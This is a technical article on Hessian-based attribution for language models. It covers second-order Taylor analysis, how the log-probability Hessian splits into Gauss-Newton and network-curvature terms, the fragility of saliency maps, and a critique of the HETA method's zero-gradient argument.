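# Hessian-based explanations of large neural networks and the cost of block Hessians of output log-probabilities

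## Gradients, Hessians and what an attribution is asked to do

Hessian-based explanation methods use the second derivatives of a neural network's output with respect to its input to estimate which parts of the input mattered and how they acted together. For a language model, the parts are tokens (words and word fragments), and the output is usually the probability of one particular next token. An attribution gives each input token a score for its contribution to that output. Most gradient-based attribution methods use only first derivatives, because backpropagation computes all of them in a single backward pass. First derivatives give a linear approximation of the network around the input, and second derivatives add its curvature there. There are vastly more second derivatives, so whether they are worth computing depends on what the attribution is for.

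### The model as a function of its embeddings

A decoder-only model, the usual design for text generation, predicts each token from the tokens before it. It first turns every token into an embedding, a vector of d numbers, so that T tokens enter the network as T times d input coordinates, written X = (e₁, e₂, …). From X the network computes a logit, or raw score, for every item in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Choose one target token y and take the logarithm of its probability:

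f(X) = log P(y | X)

The target log-probability f is a single number that depends on all the embeddings. Real text only produces embeddings from a fixed list, but f is defined for any vectors of the right size, so one can differentiate it. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) start from the same function in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*.

The gradient of f contains its T × d first derivatives, and gᵢ denotes the d of them that belong to token i. A Jacobian contains the first derivatives of several outputs, such as all the logits, with one row per output. The input Hessian H contains the second derivatives of f. Each entry is the rate at which the derivative in one coordinate changes as another coordinate changes. H consists of d × d blocks, one for each ordered pair of tokens. Block Hᵢⱼ relates token i to token j, and a diagonal block Hᵢᵢ relates token i to itself. For 100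 tokens with 768 coordinates each, the gradient has 76,800 entries and the input Hessian has about 5.9 billion, in 10,000 blocks.

Suppose now that the embedding of each token i changes by δᵢ. The second-order Taylor expansion estimates the new output as

f(X + δ) ≈ f(X) + Σᵢ gᵢᵀδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

The gradient gives only the first sum. The diagonal blocks correct it for each token's own curvature. The remaining sum runs over pairs of different tokens and counts every pair twice, so each pair contributes δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ in full. Up to third-order terms, this equals the interaction of tokens i and j, which is the effect of changing both together minus the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

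The smallest example is f = x₁x₂, where each input has one coordinate. Its derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are x₂ and x₁, which are both zero at (0,0), so a gradient gives both inputs a score of zero. But the cross derivative is 1, and for a move to (1,1) the quadratic part of the expansion is ½(1 + 1) = 1. This equals the true change exactly because f has no nonzero derivatives beyond the second. Both diagonal entries of the Hessian are zero, so a score that used only diagonal blocks would also miss the effect.

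In machine learning, "the Hessian" more often means a different matrix, the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the model's parameters. Optimizers use it, and so do influence functions, which estimate which training examples shaped a prediction. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) gives the influence of training example zᵢ on test example z as −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ), where L is the loss, all derivatives are with respect to the parameters, and H is the parameter Hessian averaged over the training set. H has a row for every weight in the network and must be inverted. The input Hessian has a row for every embedding coordinate of one prompt, needs no training data, and enters the Taylor expansion without inversion. Some numerical techniques apply to both matrices, but influence scores rank training examples, while attributions rank tokens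 in the prompt.

### Attribution from gradients alone

Three first-order methods are the usual points of comparison. The simplest is the gradient norm, ‖gᵢ‖, which scores a token by the length of its gradient. The method carries over from images. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) took the norm over a pixel's three colour channels; for a token, the norm is taken over its d embedding coordinates. It requires one forward and one backward pass and no baseline (a reference input to compare against). As Samek and colleagues point out, taking the norm discards the sign, so a large score does not show whether the token counts for or against the output.

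Input x Gradient keeps the sign. It scores token i as eᵢᵀgᵢ, which also takes one forward and one backward pass. This score is the first-order estimate of how much f would fall if a zero vector replaced the token's embedding, so the method has an implicit baseline of zero. The estimate can be far off when f is curved. For example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has gradient (1,1) at (1,1), so the two scores are 1 each and sum to 2, but f(1,1) − f(0,0) is only 1.

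Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients to deal with a more basic failure. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the function rises from 0 to 1, but it is flat from x = 1 onward, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and the only input there is gets no credit. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. For coordinate i the score is

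IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

and a token's score is the sum over its d coordinates. The scores satisfy completeness: they add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice a sum over m points replaces the integral, at m forward and backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the right total, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

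For text, they recommend all-zero embeddings as the baseline. They acknowledge that no token has such an embedding, but defend the choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. The attributions depend heavily on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with x₁x₂ at (1,1). From the baseline (0,0) each input gets ½, while from (1,0) the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both answers are correct, because each decomposes the change from a different baseline. Later authors found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaced those claims with four sets of axioms, each of which uniquely identifies Integrated Gradients within a class of attribution methods.

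Integrated Gradients uses no second derivatives, and yet curvature enters its scores. If f is quadratic, the integral has a closed form. With g and H taken at the baseline and δ = x − x′, token i receives

gᵢᵀδᵢ + ½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σⱼ≠ᵢ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

which is its own first-order term, its own curvature term and half of every interaction it takes part in. So the method does account for interactions in its totals. It cannot tell which pairs they came from. A Hessian method that only wants better totals per token has to beat a competitor that already contains much of the same information, at a few dozen to a few hundred gradient evaluations.

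### What second derivatives can add

The input Hessian can improve the estimate of how f changes when the input changes by a finite amount. Removing or replacing a token is a large step in embedding space, and a linear estimate may be poor over that distance. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on image classifiers in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*. They searched for the input change that would raise the loss most, under a penalty on its size, and took the size of the change at each pixel as that pixel's importance. One version approximated the loss with the gradient alone, and the other with the gradient and the Hessian. The loss is the negative log-probability of the label, so its Hessian is that of f with the sign reversed. On 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 network, the two versions gave nearly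 the same map when the classifier was confident and clearly different maps when it was not. Singla and colleagues conjectured that the second-order map is more faithful in the uncertain cases, but comparing the maps shows only that they differ.

Pramanik and colleagues make a stronger argument for second derivatives, based on inputs where the gradient is zero. By Taylor's theorem, the change in f from x₀ to x equals the gradient term plus ½(x − x₀)ᵀ∇²f(ξ)(x − x₀), for some point ξ on the line between them. If the gradient at x₀ is zero, the curvature term must account for the whole change. But the theorem uses the Hessian at ξ, whose location is unknown, while a method that computes the Hessian at the input uses a different matrix. This can matter a lot, as in their own example of log(1 + exp(z)) with z far below zero, where the gradient is almost zero. At z = −10, the first and second derivatives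 are both about 0.000045. Moving to z = 5 raises the function by about 5, but the second-order estimate made at z = −10 predicts a rise of about 0.006. The Hessian at the input helps when the gradient vanishes at a peak, a trough or a saddle, as it does for x₁x₂ at the origin. On a plateau, the Hessian is also close to zero, so it reveals little more than the gradient does.

The same problem occurs in a saturated example from Sarpong and Commey, f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1 with baseline 0. The true difference in f is 0.993. The gradient at the input gives an estimate of 0.034, and adding the second-order term raises it to about 0.118, an eighth of the true difference. Integrated Gradients recovers the full difference because its path extends beyond the flat region.

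Hessians can also measure interactions between tokens, which an attribution with one score per token cannot do. In the sentence "this movie was not bad", the effect of "bad" depends on the "not" before it. The Hessian blocks that pair different tokens capture this kind of dependence through cross derivatives. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) derives Integrated Hessians by applying Integrated Gradients to its own output. The resulting method averages these cross derivatives between a baseline and the input.

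The input Hessian also measures how fast a gradient explanation itself changes when the input moves. For a small step δ,

∇f(X + δ) − ∇f(X) ≈ Hδ

so strong curvature means that two almost identical inputs can have very different gradients. In the late 2010s this became the standard account of why saliency maps, the images that mark the pixels important to a classifier, are fragile.

Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 correctly classified ImageNet images and searched for small perturbations that would change the saliency map but not the predicted label. They attacked simple gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference input. Even when they just randomly added or subtracted 8 from each pixel value, the original and new maps shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 most salient pixels. Deliberate attacks changed the maps far more. In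 one case, the saliency for a correctly classified trailer truck moved to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to attack, but its maps still changed.

Their explanation uses a toy model with score S = q(wᵀx), where q is a nonlinear function. The relative change in its gradient under a perturbation δ is wᵀδ · q″/q′. If each coordinate moves by a small amount ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, wᵀδ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of fixed length, that sum can grow with the square root of the number of inputs, so many imperceptible changes can add up to a large one. Here the same perturbation also changes the prediction. In deeper networks, the direction that changes the explanation differs from the one that changes the prediction, so an explanation can change completely while the label stays the same.

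Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further by steering the explanation map toward a target they chose. They changed an image by gradient descent, with one penalty for the distance between its explanation and the target map and another for any change in the network's output. This could give a picture of a dog the explanation of a picture of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on a VGG-16 network, with 100 images for each, and got similar results on three other architectures. No classification changed, and the median change in the output was on the order of 0.001.

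Dombrowski and colleagues also proved a bound for the gradient method. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. When the input moves along that surface, the normalized gradient changes by at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance travelled. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that limiting the Hessian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, also limits how much the gradient can change. As a remedy, Dombrowski and colleagues computed the explanation on a copy of the network with ReLU replaced by softplus, a smooth version of it. With enough smoothing, this largely restored the original map and required a single forward and backward pass.

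Two qualifications apply when extending these results to language models. The first is that both teams attacked ReLU networks, whose class scores have zero second derivatives almost everywhere, so they had to substitute softplus during the search to get a usable signal. The images they found also worked against the original networks. A zero Hessian at one point therefore does not guarantee a stable explanation, since the gradient can jump at a kink nearby. The second is that a person editing a prompt can only swap one token for another, not change an embedding by a tiny amount. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest discretizing the inputs as a possible defence. They also maintain that the saliency method is not at fault, because it correctly gives the local sensitivity at both inputs and the network itself behaves differently at each. On that reading, strong curvature means a gradient score may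 be valid only close to the input.

These uses require different information about H, so a method that works well for one can be useless for another. Estimating the effect of a finite change requires the product δᵀHδ for one particular edit δ, measuring interactions requires the off-diagonal blocks, and assessing stability requires a bound on how much H can stretch any small step.

### Faithfulness and AOPC

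Researchers compare Hessian-based and gradient-only attributions by asking which is more faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. The usual test is to alter the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see how the output changes.

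Samek and colleagues turned this test into the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. They ranked the regions of an image by score, destroyed them one after another from the top, and recorded the classifier's output after each step. With x⁽⁰⁾ for the intact input and x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the input after k removals,

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L,

averaged over a test set. A higher value means that the output fell sooner, so the ranking found regions the classifier relied on. In their experiments L was 100, each region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, and random values replaced its contents. Gradient norms did badly. On one of the three image collections, SUN397, they scored below a random ordering. Samek and colleagues put this down partly to the question a gradient answers: it tells which small change would make the image more or less like a car, and an AOPC test asks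 which regions make it count as a car now.

For text, *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) uses a simpler form, the average drop in the predicted class's probability after altering the top K% of words. It gives results both for deleting the words and for replacing them with padding tokens, because the two can lead to different conclusions, so an AOPC value is hard to interpret without knowing the removal rule. A deeper problem is that an altered input may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. This led Sundararajan and colleagues to prefer axioms to tests of this kind.

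Other criteria can contradict AOPC. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when one removes the tokens an explanation selects, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only those tokens, and lower is better. Suppose again that the output is x₁x₂ at (1,1) and that removing an input sets it to zero, and suppose an explanation selects only x₁. Removing x₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0, which is the best possible comprehensiveness, but keeping only x₁ also lowers it to 0, which is the worst possible sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two criteria can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also disagree in this way with infidelity, the squared error when one uses an attribution to predict the effect of random perturbations. They regard the criteria as tests of different claims, so the choice among them depends on what the explanation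 is supposed to show. That choice can determine which method scores best on inputs that matter only in combination, where second derivatives are most useful.

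## Where the curvature of a log-probability comes from and when it vanishes

The softmax at the end of a language model is curved, so the target log-probability f has nonzero second derivatives even when the logits are linear functions of the embeddings. Any curvature in the logits adds a second term to the input Hessian. Separating the two terms shows when the Hessian contains information that the gradient lacks, and when the Hessian and gradient are both close to zero.

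### The two parts of the Hessian

Let zₖ be the logit of vocabulary item k, pₖ its probability, and y the target. Then

f = z_y − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

and the derivative of f with respect to zₖ is 1[k = y] − pₖ, where 1[k = y] equals 1 for the target and 0 for every other item. By the chain rule, the gradient of f is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

∇f = Σₖ (1[k = y] − pₖ) ∇zₖ

Differentiating again produces two kinds of terms, because both the weights and the logit gradients can change with the input. With J for the Jacobian of the logits and diag(p) for the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal,

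H = −Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σₖ (1[k = y] − pₖ) ∇²zₖ

The first part is the Gauss-Newton term, which treats the network as linear and keeps only the curvature of the softmax. The second is the network curvature term. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (Botev, Ritter and Barber, 2017) uses the same split for the parameter Hessian, and other authors call the two parts the outer-product Hessian and the functional Hessian. The chain rule gives the same form for derivatives with respect to weights or inputs.

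The Gauss-Newton term has a fixed sign. For an edit δ, the vector Jδ contains the linearized change in every logit, and

δᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jδ = Varₚ(Jδ)

is the variance of those changes when each vocabulary item counts in proportion to its probability. A variance is never negative, so the Gauss-Newton term bends f downward or leaves it straight. It has no effect only if the edit moves every logit by the same amount. Singla and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for the loss, −f, where the sign is positive.

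The Gauss-Newton term also has rank at most V − 1 for a vocabulary of V items, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The limit is usually much tighter in a language model, because the logits are linear functions of one final hidden state. If that state has d coordinates, the same number as a token embedding, the rank is at most d. For the 100-token prompt with 768 coordinates per token, the rank is therefore at most 768 out of a possible 76,800.

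The network curvature term has neither restriction. It can curve up in some directions and down in others, because the target's logit has a positive weight, all the others have negative weights, and each ∇²zₖ can itself have mixed curvature. Its rank can be as high as T × d. When targets are drawn from the model's own predictions, the weights average to zero and the term disappears, which is why Fisher-based scores can leave it out.

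### What confidence does to the gradient and the Hessian

Both derivatives shrink as p_y approaches 1. To see by how much, let qₖ = pₖ/(1 − p_y) be the share of the remaining probability that goes to alternative k, and define

m = ∇z_y − Σₖ≠y qₖ∇zₖ

which is the gradient of the target's logit minus the average gradient of its alternatives. The variance above then splits into a difference between the target and the alternatives and a spread among the alternatives, and the exact result is

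∇f = (1 − p_y) m

H = (1 − p_y) [−p_y mmᵀ − C + N]

C is the covariance matrix of the logit gradients among the alternatives, and N is ∇²z_y minus the q-weighted average of the other logits' Hessians. The first two terms in the brackets form the Gauss-Newton term, and N gives the network curvature term.

The gradient and both parts of the Hessian carry the same factor, 1 − p_y, so when high confidence flattens the gradient, it flattens the Hessian too. With a vocabulary of two items and a logit difference that is linear in the input with slope 1, the log-probability f has slope 1 − p_y and second derivative −p_y(1 − p_y). At p_y = 0.5 these are 0.5 and −0.25; at p_y = 0.99 they are 0.01 and −0.0099.

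Explaining the logit z_y instead of its log-probability removes the factor. The gradient is then ∇z_y and the Hessian is ∇²z_y, with no Gauss-Newton term. But two models with identical predictions can have completely different logit attributions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function of the input to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds that function's gradient to every logit gradient. The same change would alter every logit Hessian but not H, because the weights in the network curvature term sum to zero and a variance doesn't change when all items shift by the same amount.

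*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that this could happen by accident, since two training runs may produce models with the same outputs but very different logit gradients. It also describes inputs that move all logits at the same rate K. Each logit's gradient with respect to such an input is K, which can be arbitrarily large, while the probabilities do not change.

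A difference between two logits avoids the ambiguity but requires naming a competing class. The log-odds, log(p_y/(1 − p_y)), avoid it without naming one. Their gradient is exactly m and their Hessian is N − C, so they lose the factor 1 − p_y but, like the softmax, don't change when the same quantity is added to every logit. For evaluation, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that pixel-deletion tests also track the change in probability or accuracy, since the change in a logit may not reflect the classifier's decision.

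### Why ReLU networks have only one part and transformers have both

Botev and colleagues show where the network curvature term arises by computing the Hessian backward, one layer at a time. Take an ordinary feedforward network with activation function a, and let Kₗ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the inputs of the activations in layer l. Then

Kₗ = BₗWₗ₊₁ᵀ Kₗ₊₁ Wₗ₊₁Bₗ + Dₗ

where W contains the weights, Bₗ is a diagonal matrix of first derivatives a′, and Dₗ is a diagonal matrix of second derivatives a″, each multiplied by the gradient of the loss at that unit's output. The recursion starts from the softmax curvature at the top. The first term passes curvature down from the layer above, and Dₗ adds the layer's own. Multiplying by the first layer's weights on both sides gives the input Hessian.

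ReLU is made of two straight pieces, so a″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. Every Dₗ is then zero, and the only curvature that reaches the input comes from the softmax. The logits of such a network are linear within each region between kinks, so a Hessian method applied to one of them would return only zeros. Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to train on the trace of a logit's Hessian, so they replaced ReLU with softplus to make the trace non-zero.

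Transformers have several sources of curvature. In *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024) derive the Hessian of a self-attention layer with respect to its weights. They note that the token embeddings enter the layer several times, as queries, keys and values, and that its softmax is not piecewise linear. The softmax's second derivatives appear in the functional part of their Hessian. The block for the value weights has no functional part, because the output is linear in the values once the attention weights are fixed.

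The same structure matters for inputs. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with values v₁ and v₂, and its output is av₁ + (1 − a)v₂, where the attention weight a is the logistic function of a score s. The second derivative in s is a(1 − a)(1 − 2a)(v₁ − v₂), which is zero at a = 0.5. The cross derivative between s and v₁ is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at that point, because changing the score changes the weight on v₁. This is one way a transformer creates interactions between tokens. When a is close to 0 or 1, both derivatives are small, so attention can saturate just as the output softmax does.

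The feedforward layers add curvature through smooth activation functions. GELU and SiLU, two common replacements for ReLU, have second derivatives of about 0.80 and 0.50 at zero, which quickly approach zero for inputs far from zero. Many models also use gating, which multiplies SiLU(u) by v, where u and v are linear functions of the input. When u is large and positive, SiLU(u) is close to u, so the product is almost exactly uv and its cross derivative with respect to u and v is near 1. Normalization layers divide a vector by a measure of its own size, so each output coordinate depends jointly on all the input coordinates.

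One cannot estimate the total from any one of these components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) examines attribution patching, which uses a gradient to predict the effect of replacing an internal activation. Across three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the linear estimate with the local second derivative gave an error above 750%, which was larger than the error without the correction.

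### Confident predictions with many classes

For ReLU networks, Singla and colleagues prove that the Hessian adds almost nothing to the gradient when a classifier is confident and has many classes. Their theorem assumes c classes, with probability 1 − (c − 1)ε for the predicted class and ε for each of the others. As c grows and ε shrinks so that cε approaches zero, the Hessian of the loss approaches a rank-one matrix whose only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is parallel to the gradient.

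The proof works with the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ. Ignoring terms in ε², its eigenvalues are cε once, ε repeated c − 2 times, and zero once. The part belonging to the largest eigenvalue has a Frobenius norm of cε, and the rest together have a norm of ε√(c − 2). With 1,000 classes, the leading part is about 32 times as large. Its eigenvector is proportional to (1 − c, 1, …, 1), and so is the vector p minus the label, which multiplies the logit gradients to give the gradient of the loss. With g for that gradient, this leads to

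H_loss ≈ ggᵀ / ((c − 1)ε)

A second theorem gives the consequence for attribution. The paper's saliency map is the best input change Δ under a penalty of λ‖Δ‖². Using the gradient g alone, this change is g/(2λ). Adding the Hessian H_loss makes it (2λI − H_loss)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix and λ must exceed half the largest eigenvalue of H_loss for a maximum to exist. If H_loss is a multiple of ggᵀ, the two changes point in the same direction and differ only in length, so they look the same once the saliency map is rescaled for display.

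The eigenvalues in the proof are those of diag(p) − ppᵀ, but the Hessian in the theorem also contains the logit gradients, which can magnify a direction that is negligible in diag(p) − ppᵀ. Suppose a model has a single input x, evaluated at 0, and 1,001 classes. The predicted class has a constant logit, 500 others have logits that rise with x at rate 1, and the remaining 500 have logits that fall at the same rate. If these 1,000 classes each have probability ε, their effects on the gradient cancel and g = 0. The rank-one formula then gives a Hessian of zero, but the true second derivative of the loss is 1,000ε, the total probability outside the predicted class. In the notation above, the theorem requires C to be small compared with mmᵀ. This is plausible when the alternatives' gradients point in many unrelated directions, because C then has only a small component along each.

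Singla and colleagues' simulation is of this favourable kind because it uses a linear model with random weights. They first fixed the top probability at 0.9999 and raised the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. They then held the number of classes at 100 and lowered ε from 0.005 to 0.000001. The relative error of the rank-one formula fell quickly in both cases.

The theorem explains the ImageNet result of Singla and colleagues, in which the first-order and second-order maps nearly agreed only when the classifier was confident. They compared the maps by scaling both solutions to the same length and measuring the norm of the difference. They repeated this on the same images with an SE-ResNet-50, whose sigmoid functions give the logits some curvature, and saw a similar trend. The theorem does not cover that network, so the result suggests that the network curvature term had little effect for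 these images. They do not establish theoretically what happens when confidence is low or there are few classes.

### From 1,000 classes to 100,000 tokens

The number of tokens with a real chance matters more to the theorem than the size of the vocabulary, so a language model does not necessarily benefit from having a vocabulary a hundred times as large as ImageNet's set of labels. Suppose one token has probability 1 − 2η, two alternatives have probability η each, and the rest have practically none. The non-negligible eigenvalues of diag(p) − ppᵀ are then 3η(1 − 2η) and η, a ratio of less than three to one, and 100,000 further tokens with negligible probability do not change it. With just one plausible alternative, C vanishes and the Gauss-Newton term has exactly rank one. The approximation is therefore good when there is one alternative or a great many dissimilar ones, but it can be poor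 when there are a handful, which is common in text.

The assumption of confidence is also more demanding with 100,000 tokens, because the alternatives must average a probability of only 10⁻⁷ to total 1%. Many next-token predictions are far less certain, since several words could continue the sentence. At the other extreme, when all tokens are equally likely, diag(p) − ppᵀ has V − 1 equal eigenvalues and no leading direction.

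The parameter Hessian of a classifier with c classes often has about c − 1 large eigenvalues, as *Dissecting Hessian* (Wu et al., 2020) discusses. This is consistent with the rank-one result, because the parameter Hessian averages over training examples from all the classes.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measured the softmax curvature of LLaMA-3.2 1B at the final hidden state. The relevant matrix there is Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where W converts the hidden state into logits. Averaged over 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, the top eigenvalue made up about 37% of the trace and the top ten about 65%. It took roughly a thousand eigenvalues to approach the full trace.

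These figures look far from rank one partly because they are measured against the trace rather than the Frobenius norm. Even under the assumptions of Singla and colleagues, the leading eigenvalue cε is only about half the trace, because the other c − 2 eigenvalues are small but numerous. They count for much less in the Frobenius norm, which squares them. The measurement also stops at the hidden state, and the rest of the network can stretch or shrink each direction before it reaches the embeddings. Still, the measurement shows that a few directions dominate in practice and that one direction does not capture all of the softmax's curvature.

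The largest obstacle to extending the theorem is the network curvature term N. It has the same factor 1 − p_y as the rest of the Hessian, so high confidence does not make it negligible by comparison. A version of the theorem for transformers would need a separate reason for N to be small compared with mmᵀ. The SE-ResNet result is somewhat encouraging, but that network is mostly piecewise linear, while a transformer has attention, smooth activations and normalization in every layer.

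The term −p_y(1 − p_y)mmᵀ, which equals −(p_y/(1 − p_y))∇f∇fᵀ, is present for any vocabulary and any architecture. Its diagonal block for token i is a multiple of gᵢgᵢᵀ, whose trace is the squared gradient norm, so a score based on the trace of this term would rank the tokens exactly as the gradient norm does. Its off-diagonal blocks are multiples of gᵢgⱼᵀ, so every two tokens with non-zero gradients appear to interact, even if each adds a fixed amount to the logits regardless of the other. They appear to interact because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the second piece of evidence for an answer raises its log-probability less than the first. Whether to report this as an interaction depends on whether one wants to explain the probability or the computation that produced the logits.

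### Does curvature reveal influence where the gradient vanishes?

Pramanik and colleagues motivate HETA, their token score, with the Taylor argument described earlier, that where the gradient is zero, curvature must account for any change in the output. The Hessian at the input may miss that change, depending on why the gradient is zero.

Taylor's theorem in this form requires second derivatives to exist along the whole path. One of the examples that Pramanik and colleagues give, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), does not meet that condition on the path from the origin to (2.1, 0). The function rises from 0 to 0.1 along this path, but its gradient at the origin is zero. The increase comes from the kink at x₁ + x₂ = 2, which the Hessian does not capture because it is zero at the origin and at every other point where it exists.

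The same failure occurs for min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1,1), an example that looks more like something a language model might do. Either input alone is enough for the maximum output of 1, as when a prompt states the same fact twice. The gradient and the Hessian are both zero. Setting one input to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. The inputs therefore have a strong interaction of −1, which no derivative at (1,1) detects.

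Smooth functions do satisfy the theorem, but it uses the curvature at an unknown intermediate point. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) draws the same distinction for curvature probes: they estimate the curvature at the starting point, and not the full error of a linear estimate over a finite change. For softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), the difference remains large even closer to the bend than in the earlier example at z = −10. At z = −5, its slope is 0.00669 and its curvature is 0.00665. A step of 6, to z = 1, has these effects:

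| | Change in softplus |
|---|---|
| True change | 1.307 |
| First-order estimate | 0.040 |
| Second-order estimate | 0.160 |

The second-order estimate is four times as large as the first-order one and still misses 88% of the change. It would be correct if it used the curvature at about z = −2.5, which is more than ten times the curvature at −5. Adding higher-order terms would not help either, because the Taylor series of softplus around −5 diverges for steps longer than about 5.9, and this step is 6.

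This example is also an exact model of a confident prediction. With two vocabulary items and a logit difference u in favour of the target, f = −log(1 + exp(−u)), which is softplus with both signs reversed. At u = 5 the target has a probability of 99.3%. An edit that lowers u by 6 reduces this probability to 27%, and f falls by 1.307. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.040, and adding the Hessian term raises the predicted fall to 0.160. So when a model is almost certain and one token is responsible, the gradient and the Hessian at the original prompt poorly predict the effect of removing that token.

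With GELU, which Pramanik and colleagues mention as another nearly flat case, the second-order correction can make the estimate worse. GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and at −3 its slope is −0.012 and its curvature is −0.031. Moving the input from −3 to 1 raises the function by 0.845, but the first-order estimate of the change is −0.048 and the second-order estimate is −0.296. Both estimates have the wrong sign, and the second-order estimate has the larger error.

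The argument holds when opposing effects cancel and make the gradient zero. The simplest case is x₁x₂ at the origin, and transformers contain similar functions. A gated unit SiLU(u)·v has zero gradient at u = v = 0, but its cross derivative there is 0.5. Dividing (x₁, x₂) by its length gives a first coordinate of x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²), which has zero gradient at (1,0) but a second derivative of −1 in x₂.

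The output softmax can produce such cancellations too, even if the logits are linear. Take three items with logits 0, x and −x, where the first is the target. At x = 0 all three are equally likely, and a small change in x raises one competitor's probability as much as it lowers the other's, so the gradient of f is zero. The second derivative is −2/3. Moving to x = 2 lowers f by 1.04. The second-order estimate is a fall of 1.33, which is too large but much closer than the gradient's estimate of zero. In the formula for H, the gradient is zero because m is zero, but 1 − p_y is 2/3 and C is not zero, so H is not zero.

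How to treat a zero gradient depends on its cause, because saturation also shrinks the Hessian while cancellation does not. For a token's whole gradient to cancel, all d of its coordinates must be zero at once, which would be a coincidence in a trained model. The gradient is much more likely to be nearly perpendicular to one particular edit δ, and then the second-order term δᵀHδ may well be larger than the first-order term. The case for second derivatives is therefore stronger for predicting the effects of specific replacements than for detecting the influence of tokens whose gradient is zero in every direction.

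The motivating examples for HETA all involve saturation: a flat ReLU region, an Integrated Gradients path that stays inside one, and the tails of softplus and GELU. Pramanik and colleagues also claim a general bound, that if every eigenvalue of the Hessian at the intermediate point has magnitude at least μ, the error of the gradient-only estimate is at least ½μ‖δ‖². The proof doesn't account for positive and negative eigenvalues offsetting each other. For x₁x₂, the eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the bound implies an error of at least ½ for a move from (0,0) to (1,0). But the function stays at zero throughout that move, so the gradient's estimate of zero is exact.

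In a remark after the proof, they concede that the error may be small in flat or sign-cancelling directions, and add that curvature terms are least needed there. That is true if the function stays flat as far as the new input. If the flat region ends sooner, the gradient's error is large, and the Hessian at the starting point does not show this error.

### Looking beyond a single point

All the failures on plateaus happen because derivatives at a point describe the function only near that point. One remedy is to accumulate gradients along a path, as Integrated Gradients does. Along the path from (0,0) to (1,1), min(x₁ + x₂, 1) rises only over the first half, so each input receives a score of ½. For the softplus step from −5 to 1, gradients at six evenly spaced midpoints give an estimated change of 1.299, and the true change is 1.307.

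Pramanik and colleagues object that a path can also lie entirely in a flat region. In their example, the path runs from (−1,−1) to (0,0), where ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) is zero throughout, and both inputs get a score of zero. But the output is the same at both ends, so there is no difference to explain. The example shows that the baseline was a poor choice for measuring how these inputs can affect the output. A path that crosses the kink would give them nonzero scores.

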